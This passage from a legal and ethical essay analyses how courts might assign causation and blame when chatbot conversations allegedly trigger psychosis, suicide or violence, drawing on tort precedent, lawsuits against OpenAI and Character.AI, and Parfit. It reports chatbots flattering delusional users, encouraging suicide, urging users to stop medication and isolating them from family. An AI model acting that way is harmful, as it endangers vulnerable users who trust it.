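The claimant bears the initial burden of proving causation. The invented man can meet it easily because, in the assumed figures, nobody like him fell ill at 23 without the chats. A real claimant might have to rely on population studies and the doubling-of-risk test.

The burden of proof then shifts, at least in part, to the defendant. Friendly quoted *Evans*, an earlier decision of his court, which reduces damages if the defendant "succeeds in establishing" that the claimant's condition was bound to worsen. Canadian law reduces damages if there was a measurable risk that the loss would have happened anyway, and nobody has to prove that this was more likely than not.

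The burden of proof matters when experts can offer only a range for the chance that the claimant would have fallen ill anyway. With a range of zero to 60%, the hypothetical man's weighted award could be anything from $490,000 to $1,000,000. If the company has to prove the chance, it will struggle to establish any figure above zero, and he should get close to the full amount. If he has to disprove it, he gets $490,000. FormsWorkflow reproduces an Illinois jury instruction for injured railway workers that favours the claimant on a similar point. Jurors should award damages only for the aggravation of an earlier condition, but if they can't separate the aggravation from the earlier condition, the employer pays for all of it.

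In criminal cases the prosecution has to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, so uncertainty about timing can decide the verdict. In *Oxendine v. State* (Supreme Court of Delaware, 1987), a father's girlfriend pushed his six-year-old son into a bathtub, tearing the boy's intestines. The injury would have killed him. The next morning his father beat him, and he died that day. A jury convicted both adults of manslaughter.

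The father appealed. One of the prosecution's medical experts could not separate the effects of the two injuries. When the prosecutor asked another whether the second injury had accelerated the death, he answered, "I do not know." An expert called by the girlfriend later said that a second blow would have shortened the boy's life, but the judges held that this came too late, because the prosecution needed such evidence before it finished presenting its case. The judges threw out the father's manslaughter conviction and substituted assault.

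In *Oxendine*, the judges asked whether the boy would "have died when he died" without the second injury. By that test, the father would have caused the death if he had shortened the boy's life by an hour, but not if he had only made the boy's last hours more painful. A civil court would still make him pay for the added pain. Other American courts have also counted hastening a death as killing. An opinion on Counsel Stack, a legal database, quotes a ruling that a man was guilty if his shot hastened the death of someone another gunman had already mortally wounded.

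The Supreme Court of Delaware later limited the eggshell rule in criminal law too, in *Cannon v. State of Delaware* (2018). A 16-year-old had attacked a classmate in a school bathroom for less than a minute, causing only minor injuries. The classmate died within two hours from a heart condition that nobody knew she had. One study found the condition in 2.2 of every million children. The court accepted that the classmate would not have died that morning without the attack, but held that this was not criminally negligent homicide because her death was too remote from any risk the attacker should have noticed.

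An AI company could not rely on *Cannon* so easily. Psychotic disorders are common enough that a company with hundreds of millions of users can be sure many of them are vulnerable. But the prosecution would also have to show that the company's failure to see the danger was a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

### The case for each rule

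If all 100 men sue, weighted awards might seem best because their total would equal the harm the company did. Forty men lost $1,000,000 each and 60 lost $150,000 each, for a total of $49 million. Weighted awards would also total $49 million, while full awards would total $100 million and awards for three years only would total $15 million.

These totals affect what a company will spend on safety. Suppose it could have kept all 100 men well for $20 million. If it expected to pay only $15 million in damages, it would save money by letting them fall ill. It would pay for the precaution if it expected weighted or full awards. But full awards would also give it a reason to spend $60 million to prevent $49 million of harm, or to turn away anyone with a psychiatric history, including people the chatbot would have helped.

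That objection to full awards is weaker in practice because many injured people never sue. If only half of these men sued, full awards would cost the company $50 million, which is almost exactly the value of the harm it caused to all of them. Weighted awards would cost it $24.5 million.

It also seems unfair to reduce the man's award because of uncertainty about how his life would have gone, since the company's wrong created that uncertainty. A discount for vulnerability also makes it cheaper to injure people who are already disadvantaged. And it gives the company a reason to search the psychiatric records of the claimant's whole family, which might deter some people from suing. Friendly added that the eggshell rule is less severe than it appears because liability insurance spreads the risk.

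The crumbling skull rule is meant to put the claimant in the position he would have been in without the injury, not a better one. If the man would certainly have fallen ill at 26, a million dollars would include 17 years of losses that the company did not cause. This is a good argument for paying $150,000 when the later illness was certain, but a poor one when the claimant had a 40% chance of never falling ill, because the $150,000 includes nothing for the loss of that chance.

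Weighted awards add up to the right total, but every man receives the wrong amount. Each of the 40 new cases gets $510,000 too little, and each of the 60 hastened cases gets $340,000 too much. Nobody can tell the two groups apart, so nobody could set the correct award for every man. Weighting is therefore the best approach when the evidence supports a specific figure. When it supports only a wide range, the claimant should get the benefit of the doubt once he has proved that the company wronged him and that the wrong made him ill.

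### Limits on claims for purely mental injury

A chatbot injures people through words, and courts have long been wary of claims for mental injury without physical injury. The Second Circuit noted in 1970 that some American courts rejected such claims altogether. New York allowed them if the injury had definite physical symptoms "capable of clear medical proof", which is why Steinhauser could sue even though the collision had not physically injured her. The hypothetical man's hospital records would help show that his illness was genuine, though the company might dispute whether delusions are physical symptoms.

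The Supreme Court of Canada imposed a different limit in *Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008). Mustapha developed severe depression and anxiety after seeing a dead fly in an unopened bottle of drinking water. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada denies recovery in fly in the bottle case* explains that the trial judge considered his particular vulnerability and awarded him damages. The Supreme Court disagreed with that approach and asked whether the supplier should have foreseen serious mental injury in a person of ordinary fortitude. It quoted an English judgment that the law "will not impose liability for the exceptional frailty of certain individuals".

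A second article on Mondaq quotes the standard as a "real risk", meaning one that a reasonable person would not dismiss as far-fetched, so the harm doesn't have to be probable.

The test of ordinary fortitude helps decide whether a defendant is liable at all, while the eggshell rule governs how much a liable defendant owes. Mustapha failed the Canadian test because a fly would not make a robust person severely depressed. Steinhauser would probably have passed it, because a heavy blow from an oncoming car could traumatise a robust teenager. Damages would then have covered her full illness, including the part due to her predisposition.

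The law needs some such limit, or anyone who writes a sad song or sends a blunt email could be liable for a stranger's breakdown. But the limit is a serious obstacle to the invented man's claim. Most people who talk to chatbots every night do not become psychotic, and the company could argue that a person of ordinary fortitude would have been tired and perhaps a little conceited after six weeks.

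He could reply that six weeks of lost sleep, isolation and flattery might foreseeably make even a robust person seriously depressed. If foreseeable depression is enough, the eggshell rule would make the company liable for his psychosis too. If he has to show that psychosis itself was foreseeable in a robust person, he will probably lose. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Knutsen on the Boundaries of Remoteness in Canadian Negligence Law*, 2026), the law professor Erik Knutsen argues that Canadian courts have left this point unclear. He warns that if they require defendants to foresee the injury too precisely, every defendant will escape liability.

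The Supreme Court of Canada has separated this question from causation. *Hemmings v. Padmore* (2026) concerned a woman who suffered severe brain damage after complications from anaesthesia during an emergency caesarean. The judges disagreed about who was liable, but Plaxton (2026) points out in *The dustbin of history?* that they all agreed to stop using the term "legal causation". Whether the wrong caused the injury is a question of fact, and whether the injury is too remote from the wrong to justify liability is a question of policy. An AI company that avoids liability under the ordinary fortitude test has therefore not shown that its chatbot did the man no harm.

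The company's knowledge of a person's vulnerability may matter more than whether an ordinary person would have been harmed. The UNC School of Government's *Proximate Cause Peculiar Susceptibility*, a North Carolina jury instruction, also starts from a person of ordinary mental condition. But if the defendant knew or had reason to know of the claimant's unusual condition, the harm counts as foreseeable and the defendant is liable for all of it.

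OpenAI knows from its own estimates that it has vulnerable users, but the North Carolina instruction refers to the condition of the particular claimant. In the invented case, the company could say that it had never heard of the man, and he could answer that he had told its chatbot every night for six weeks that he was the chosen one. If courts counted only what a company's employees had read, the company would have a legal incentive not to look for signs of psychosis in its users' chats. The words "reason to know" reduce that incentive, because they could also cover what the company would have found if it had looked.

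## Suicide, the user's own choices and the lawsuits against AI companies

Suppose the invented man had become suicidal during those six weeks and taken his own life. If his family sued, the company could admit that he would still be alive without the chats, but argue that he freely chose to die and was therefore responsible for his own death. He would not have faced this objection if he had lived and sued.

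Lawyers call this an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. The phrase is misleading because, as with remoteness, the argument isn't really about causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California appeal judge Duniway agreed with the legal scholar William Prosser that the issue arises only once it is clear that the defendant caused the harm. The court then decides whether to excuse the defendant because another cause played a more important part.

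### When suicide breaks the chain

Early American courts generally held that suicide broke the chain of causation as a matter of law, so these cases never reached a jury. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a man hurt on a train became insane and killed himself. The US Supreme Court held that neither his insanity nor his suicide was a natural and probable result of the railway's negligence.

Duniway thought this attitude came from criminal law. English common law made suicide a felony, and the authorities buried the dead person in the highway and confiscated his goods. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so Duniway felt free to reconsider the rule.

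The main exception applies when the defendant's wrong left someone so mentally ill that he could not control the impulse to kill himself, so his death was not a free choice. In *Fuller v. Preis*, Chief Judge Breitel (1974) applied this exception to Kenneth Lewis, a 43-year-old surgeon who hit his head in a car collision and drove himself home, apparently unhurt. Over the next seven months he had at least 38 seizures, gave up surgery and became constantly depressed. He killed himself after having three seizures that day. In a note to his family, he wrote that he was perfectly sane and knew exactly what he was doing.

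A jury awarded Lewis's estate $200,000 for his death, but a higher court dismissed the claim. New York's highest court then ordered a new trial. Breitel held that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation, and that a jury could find an irresistible impulse even in a man who had made a will two days earlier. He thought it obvious that no suicide has a single cause. Lewis's wife was ill and his mother had cancer, but the jury needed to find only that the collision contributed substantially to his death.

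By the same reasoning, a chat log in which someone calmly plans his death does not prove that he chose it freely, and a company cannot escape liability just by listing the user's other troubles. But Lewis's neurologist could point to brain damage, which a chatbot does not cause.

*Corrieri v. Cole* is closer to a chatbot case, and the family lost. Fritz Alexander, the trial judge in Lewis's case, described it to explain why he was not following it. A truck backed into a standing taxi and did $183 of damage. Corrieri, who had been treated for anxiety before the accident, later killed himself. His family's lawyer offered medical evidence that the accident had brought on a psychotic break that led to his death, but did not claim that he acted on an irresistible impulse. The judge dismissed the case after the lawyer's opening statement, and two higher courts agreed without giving reasons.

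Cynthia Steinhauser, by contrast, could sue under New York law for a psychosis that a minor collision had triggered. Corrieri's family alleged a similar illness but could not recover damages for the suicide that followed. If the same rules applied to chatbots, a company might owe a man damages for triggering his psychosis but owe his family nothing if he then killed himself.

English law is more favourable to the family. Thomas Corr became severely depressed after a serious accident at work for which his employer admitted liability, according to the New Law Journal, and he later killed himself. When his widow sued, the employer argued that he had fully understood what he was doing, according to the first judgment in *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*.

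The House of Lords found for her in 2008. According to i-law's summary of the case, the rule about intervening acts rests on the unfairness of making an employer pay for the informed decision of an adult of sound mind. But Corr's depression, which the accident had caused, had impaired his ability to make such a decision. The law firm Thompsons notes that he was not insane and that his widow had to show only that depression was foreseeable, not suicide. Oliphant (2008), in *Corr v IBC [2008] UKHL 13*, points out that the judges disagreed about whether a court should ever reduce damages for the dead person's own part in his death.

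The English approach suits chatbot cases better. Depression and delusions impair judgement by degrees, but the American exception requires a jury to decide whether the person who died could have resisted an impulse, something nobody can observe. California courts have softened the requirement a little. In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978), the California Court of Appeal treated an uncontrollable impulse to suicide as itself an unsound condition of the mind.

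### Intended distress and encouragement

Courts are harder on defendants who meant to cause suffering. In *Tate*, a widow and her children alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband in front of his friends and business associates until he killed himself. The court held that people who intend to cause serious mental distress can be liable for a suicide if that distress was a substantial factor in it. The family did not have to show that he was insane or that anyone could have foreseen his death.

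This exception is unlikely to help most chatbot users, because a company that wants people to keep talking does not usually want them to suffer. Knowing that some users will suffer is blameworthy, but it is different from intending it.

*Commonwealth v. Carter* shows that words alone can be enough even for a criminal conviction. In 2014, 17-year-old Michelle Carter repeatedly urged her 18-year-old boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. The trial judge found that Roy had broken off his attempt, that Carter told him to resume it, and that she then did nothing to get help. The judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction in 2019.

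Carter was not with Roy when he died, so the case weakens the argument that someone who isn't present can't cause a suicide. But her conviction depended on one moment, when he had decided to stop and she changed his mind. Lawyers in a chatbot case should look for such a moment in the logs. They would still have to show that a person was at fault for the chatbot's replies, since a chatbot can't be guilty of manslaughter and possibly no employee read the conversation.

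California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and plaintiffs suing OpenAI cite that statute. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the first eight coordinated cases include claims of negligence per se, which treats breaking a law meant to protect people as carelessness. Claims that rely on the suicide statute face an obstacle because it covers only deliberate acts.

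### Failing to help and making things worse

The last exception concerns people with a duty to prevent suicide. A psychiatric hospital in charge of a suicidal patient must take reasonable care to keep him safe. If it doesn't, it can't defend itself by pointing to the act it was supposed to prevent.

Few others have this duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that it has even less responsibility for the users of a general-purpose chatbot than a pastor has for someone he counsels in person.

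Plaintiffs can avoid this difficulty by alleging that the chatbot made things worse. The right comparison depends on whether the company had a duty to prevent suicide. If it did, the court can ask what would have happened if the chatbot had acted like the friend who got the invented man to a doctor. Otherwise, the court should ask only what would have happened if the replies had not encouraged him.

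### The suit against Character.AI and Google

The first major ruling in a chatbot suicide case came from Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died. She alleged that Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, had designed a dangerous product and marketed it to children. Brittain (2025) reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* that she also alleged he died moments after his last exchange with a chatbot.

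That timing shows that the chatbot was part of his final minutes, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused his death, because someone who has already decided to die may say goodbye to whoever is there. The earlier conversations matter more for judging whether it contributed to his decision.

Character.AI defended itself mainly on free speech grounds. Its lawyer compared the suit to earlier failed suits over songs, films and video games, according to the Daily Journal. The company also said that its chatbot was a service, not a product. Google asked the judge to rule that it could not be liable for aiding Character.AI.

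In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those for wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She also rejected Google's request and said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned particular design features.

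Judges deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Conway therefore made no finding about what caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this suit and several other families' suits, so no jury decided the question either.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

Many of the suits against OpenAI are now part of a single proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases in February in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). By December the proceeding had 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

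Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs blamed several design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, excessive agreement, efforts to prolong conversations, and constant availability that can replace human relationships. They claimed that ChatGPT can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users and worsen existing illnesses.

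A single judge can efficiently handle the issues these cases share, such as how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it. But each plaintiff still has to prove that the design harmed a particular person.

The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a software-based service. If it is a product, the plaintiffs can use strict product liability, which does not require them to prove that OpenAI was careless. Even if the plaintiffs won on this point, they would still have to prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation.

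The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who died in April 2025 at 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports his parents' allegations that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from his family when he mentioned his mental health.

OpenAI denies that its chatbot caused his death. It points to risk factors that he had described from before he used ChatGPT and, according to Bloomberg Law, says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blames misuse, because its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm.

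Murphy's order placed the Raine case in the joint proceeding over the family's opposition, but did not consider whether either account was true.

The number of referrals means little without the rest of the log. A hundred referrals would be good evidence for OpenAI if each came with a clear warning and the chatbot then refused to continue. They would be much weaker evidence if the chatbot inserted telephone numbers into conversations that otherwise encouraged him, and might even suggest that the system had detected the danger and carried on. If the chatbot also discouraged him from confiding in his family, it undermined its own advice to seek help.

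The misuse defence has a similar weakness. A boy who lies about his purpose to get round a safeguard bears some responsibility for the reply. But such safeguards exist to protect suicidal users, so a company cannot easily claim that it did not foresee having them.

### Two deaths after the same conversations

In August 2025, in Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations with GPT-4o. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. His estate alleges that the chatbot told him he was not crazy, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and eventually that his mother wanted to kill him.

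Soelberg was already unwell. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, dates his decline to 2018 and mentions his drinking and earlier suicidal behaviour. The complaint describes the chatbot's delusional world as one he "was more than ready to believe". The estate seems to be claiming that the chatbot worsened an illness, though it also says that neither death would have happened without the chatbot.

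OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because it resembled the mother's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that deciding whether the chatbot caused Adams's death might not settle whether it caused her son's, and that the company might have known of one risk and not the other.

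The ruling was procedural, but its reasoning is sound and matters for attribution. If Soelberg would have been just as psychotic without ChatGPT, but with delusions about strangers, the chatbot would have changed only the content of his illness, and his mother might still have died because of that change. His estate would have a harder case if he would have killed himself without ChatGPT.

OpenAI can say that Soelberg misused its product and chose to die, but Adams, his mother, did neither. Against her estate, the company would have to argue that his violence breaks the chain of causation. It makes a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence would be weaker against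 Adams's estate if the logs show that Soelberg repeatedly described his mother as an enemy.

### The October 2026 suits

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Four came from individuals or their families, one was a proposed class action about children's data, and eight came from state attorneys general.

One of the families is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026. The family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he later expressed suicidal thoughts. They also say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, according to Tech Justice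 Law.

If all of that is true, his is a stronger candidate for a new case than Soelberg's. But teenagers can hide distress from their families, so "no history" may mean only that nobody had noticed one. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count does not show who introduced the words, or whether his son was already in despair when he started asking about philosophy.

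Two of the other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived, and allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The rule about suicide does not apply to their cases, but they still face the problem of distinguishing an illness caused by ChatGPT from one that would have developed anyway.

In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If she followed the schedule, she did so voluntarily, but she was not choosing to die. A user's trust in bad advice is a poor reason to excuse whoever gave it, unless the user was clearly warned not to rely on it.

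The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Their examples of unsafe behavior include encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. Florida had already sued in June on similar grounds.

Consumer protection laws generally let a state sue over misleading claims without proving that the claims made a particular person ill. This makes the states' cases easier to win, but a win would be weak evidence about what caused any individual crisis. Whether OpenAI misled parents about safety is a separate question from whether Adam Raine would have died without its product.

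### Which facts would decide the cases

The plaintiffs generally argue that the company could foresee the harm because it chose features that encourage dependence and knew that vulnerable people used them. The company generally responds that the user was already ill, ignored advice to get help or misused the product, and that it had no duty to save him. Both arguments could be partly true of the same person. The table lists evidence that would help decide between them.

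| Question | Helps the plaintiff | Helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| When did the crisis begin? | After heavy use began | Before it, according to evidence from outside the chats |
| What followed advice to seek help? | Replies that undermined it | Consistent advice that the user rejected |
| Why did the user withdraw from other people? | The chatbot discouraged contact | The withdrawal came before the chats |
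| How did the user obtain harmful replies? | Through ordinary, honest conversation | By hiding his purpose to defeat safeguards |
| What did the company know? | Its own tests had shown the danger | Reasonable tests had found nothing |
| Was a safer design available? | Yes, and it would have replied differently | No, or its replies would have been much the same |

Lawyers can test the last of these by giving the user's messages to other versions of the model, much as Moore and colleagues did with their chat logs. They can compare the replies without knowing why a model chooses particular words, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said developers do not know precisely. Like Moore and colleagues' tests, the comparison would not show how the user would have responded to safer replies.

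Earlier suicidal thoughts deserve less weight than the defence gives them. They raise the risk of suicide considerably, but most people who have them never kill themselves. Suppose that among 100,000 teenagers with the same history, 100 would die by suicide within a year without the chatbot and 400 would die with it. At least 300 of those 400, or 75%, would have survived the year without the chatbot.

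If a 16-year-old who survived the year would have lived to 76, the average loss among the 400 is at least 45 years. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much any chatbot changes the risk. But they show that evidence about a user's history can't settle the causal question without an estimate of what usually happens to people with that history.

### A user who had disclosed his illness

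Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. He was already manic when he turned to GPT-4o for help in 2025. He alleges that it encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ, posed as God, and did not direct him to a doctor or a crisis line. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) reports that when Lines told GPT-4o he had attempted suicide, it replied that he was "in control of the next step". Paramedics revived him.

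Lines says that the AI "exacerbated" his episode. Most people would not attempt suicide because a chatbot agreed that they were Jesus, but under the eggshell plaintiff rule, that doesn't matter once he proves that OpenAI wronged him. The company would still not owe him damages for the mania that had already begun.

His illness could also help him prove that the defendant was careless, because he says he had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication. What counts as reasonable care depends on what the defendant knew. A waiter who serves peanuts to a customer is careless if she has just told him about her allergy, but not if he has no reason to know of it. Similarly, a reply that would otherwise be acceptable can be careless if the user has disclosed an illness. A court that used the diagnosis only to reduce his damages would ignore its relevance to whether the defendant was careless.

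OpenAI could reply, like the company in the invented case, that telling a chatbot something is not the same as telling its maker. That reply would be less convincing if, as Lines alleges, the chatbot used his diagnosis to draw him further into the conversation. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will find it hard to explain why the diagnosis could not also have prompted the chatbot to suggest a doctor.

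Even then, Lines would have to show that the suggestion would probably have helped. A man who believes he is Jesus may not take advice to see a psychiatrist, though he might have stopped sooner if the chatbot had at least refused to play the role of God. His messages from that night could show whether he was still asking for help when the replies encouraged him, and whether he had listened to anyone who disagreed.

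## Assigning moral responsibility

Lines could lose his case because he can't show that better replies would have stopped him, but that would not clear OpenAI morally. If his account is accurate, the company's chatbot encouraged the delusions of a man who had disclosed his illness, which is a bad way to treat him even if he would have ignored better advice.

How much blame someone deserves doesn't always match how much difference they made. Suppose a pharmacist fills a prescription correctly, and the customer dies of an allergy nobody knew he had. He would have lived if she hadn't filled it, but she did nothing wrong. Now suppose another pharmacist knowingly sells a customer useless heart pills, and a bus kills him before he opens the box. She should lose her job even though the sale made no difference to him.

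By the earlier figures, the hypothetical man lost twelve times as many good years if he would otherwise have stayed well as he did if the chats only hastened his illness. But the company did and knew the same things in both cases, so it can't be twelve times as blameworthy in the first. Its blame depends on how it acted, given what it knew or should have known.

### What the company knew and could change

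*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) proposes a modest standard, under which people are morally responsible for a harm they contribute to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it.

They apply this standard to novelists, game developers and AI companies. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe could not see who was reading the book, and he could change it only by publishing a new edition. A chatbot company controls less of the text than a novelist does, but it can monitor conversations as they happen and change its product at any time. The maker of Replika, a companion app, reduced erotic role-play after its chatbots sexually harassed users. Character.AI has announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18, according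 to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

Voinea and colleagues treat chatbots as fictional characters with whom users play a game of make-believe. This fits a woman they describe who has a chatbot boyfriend and says she doesn't believe he is real, but not the invented man, who was not pretending to be the chosen one. However, they also argue that companies make the pretence hard to keep up, for instance with a chatbot that tells a user how much it missed her when she didn't write. If they are right, companies can foresee that some users will come to believe the fiction.

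The conclusion that companies are responsible when chatbot use leads to harm assumes that it did lead to harm, which is often the hardest thing to establish. The argument works better as a judgement of how companies behave, because a company can be careless towards a user without harming them.

What the company knew depends partly on when it released the product. If it released the chatbot before anyone had reported such a crisis, and honest tests had found nothing, it would deserve little blame for the man's illness. If its own tests had shown that the chatbot affirmed delusions in long conversations, and it released the chatbot anyway to keep up with a competitor, its conduct would be much worse, even though the replies and the illness would be the same.

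### What the chatbot wrote, and to whom

Putting someone in danger is usually worse than failing to rescue them. A stranger on a train who doesn't notice that a man is becoming psychotic has done nothing very wrong, but a stranger who tells the man he is a prophet has. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists reported cases in which chatbots did more than agree with users. One chatbot advised a man with delusions about living in a simulation to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut all social ties. Another told a user to stop his medication and described his parents as dangerous.

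A chatbot that merely fails to help is still in a different position from the stranger on the train. It is more like a barman who has served the same man every night for six weeks and watched him get thinner and odder. The barman ought to say something, because he has more evidence than a stranger and has been selling the man the drinks.

Developers know that training a model on people's ratings tends to produce sycophancy. A company that trains its model this way can therefore expect more cases like this man's, even if nobody there decided to tell him he was the chosen one. The absence of such a decision would be a good defense if the model's agreement with him had come as a surprise.

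Responsibility also depends on the visible signs of illness. On the first night, the man might have mentioned only bad sleep and an odd idea, and a friendly reply would have been a forgivable mistake. By the fortieth night, he had been calling himself the chosen one for weeks, and the same reply would be much harder to excuse. Some models recognized such signs in the month-long test, so software can detect them.

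Perhaps no employee ever saw his messages, but that excuses the employees more than it excuses the company. A landlord who never opens the gas inspector's letters is to blame for not knowing that the boiler is leaking.

### Knowing that some users will break down

A company can't foresee which user will break down, but it can be nearly certain that some will. Suppose its replies make one user in 100,000 psychotic each year, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance of at least one case among *n* users is then

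1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

With 10,000 users, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 10%. With a million, it is above 99.99%, and with 700 million, the company should expect about 7,000 cases a year.

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on "moral mathematics", Parfit (1984) argues that we can usually ignore very small chances, but that it is a mistake to do so when they affect a very large number of people or when we take them a very large number of times. An engineer who thinks about an AI system's conversations one at a time will make this mistake.

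The company does not necessarily wrong every user who falls ill. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and we don't usually think that selling a reasonably safe car wrongs each of the dead. Every driver gets the use of a car in return for a small risk, and most would agree to that in advance. Chatbot users get help with letters, homework and code, and the company could say that this help is worth a risk of 1 in 100,000.

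But that figure is an average. If all 7,000 cases occur among the most vulnerable 1% of users, those seven million people each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the average, and the other 693 million face none. Many of the vulnerable users don't know that they are vulnerable. The company has to be able to justify the risk to them, and it will struggle to do so if a cheap change would have removed most of the danger.

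Being unable to name the people at risk doesn't excuse the company either. Someone who hides a razor blade in one of a million apples still wrongs whoever bites into it. Statistical knowledge of the risk therefore gives the company a duty to take reasonable care of each user, though not to guarantee their safety. The duty becomes more specific once a user shows signs of illness, because the company then has evidence about that person as well as about users in general.

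A start-up with 10,000 users owes each of them the same concern that a large company owes each of its users, even though the start-up will probably never harm anyone. But it may not be able to afford the same precautions. A million dollars of safety testing costs the start-up $100 per user and costs a company with 700 million users about a seventh of a cent per user, so large companies have less excuse for skipping it.

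### "It would have happened anyway"

If the man would have fallen ill on the same day no matter what anyone wrote to him, the chats would have left him no worse off. The company could then ask what he has to complain about and why it should be blamed.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines two people, X and Y, who each fire a fatal shot at the same man at the same moment. Neither makes him worse off, since the other's shot would have killed him anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither does anything wrong. Parfit traces this conclusion to the assumption that an act can be wrong only because of its own effects. He argues that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

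Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine", and said that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects his earlier view, and suggests that such acts are wrong because of the agents' intentions. For example, X meant to kill, and for all he knew Y was going to miss.

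The earlier example of the man under three stresses, any two of which would have made him ill, supports this second explanation. One stress was losing his job, and his employer may have had good reasons to dismiss him. The dismissal belongs to the harmful set as much as the chats do, so belonging to that set can't be enough to make an act wrong. The employer's knowledge and intentions must matter too.

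Judging companies by their intentions alone would let most of them off too lightly, because a chatbot company that wants subscribers does not intend to make them psychotic. A better test is whether the company disregarded a danger it knew about.

The excuse barely applies to the invented man. In his case, "anyway" means three years later, and he could have spent those years well. The company also didn't know in March that he had a 60% chance of falling ill at 26. If a burglar empties a house an hour before lightning burns it down, the owner may have lost nothing by the burglary, but the burglar can't give the lightning as his reason for going in. Likewise, the company can use a later discovery about the man's prospects to argue about how much harm it did, but not to show that it behaved well.

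### "Another chatbot would have said the same"

Whether someone else would take your place sometimes matters a great deal to what you should do. Parfit describes a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and elsewhere you could save ten other people on your own. You should obviously save the ten.

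A careful AI company could argue that if it closed, its users would move to a company with worse safeguards, so it does more good by staying in business. This may be true, and it would be a respectable reason for selling a chatbot at all. But the argument works only if the company really is more careful. The rescuer may leave the platform because he has something better to do, but a company that affirms delusions as readily as its rivals is doing no more good than they would in its place.

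Either company could use this excuse. The invented man would have fallen ill in the same week if he had used his flatmate's chatbot instead, and its maker could then have pointed to the first company. If we accept the excuse from both, nobody is to blame for an illness that the two companies could have prevented together.

The excuse is often false. In the tests described earlier, some models affirmed delusions far more often than others. A company that relies on the excuse would have to show that this user would otherwise have gone to a rival that was just as bad.

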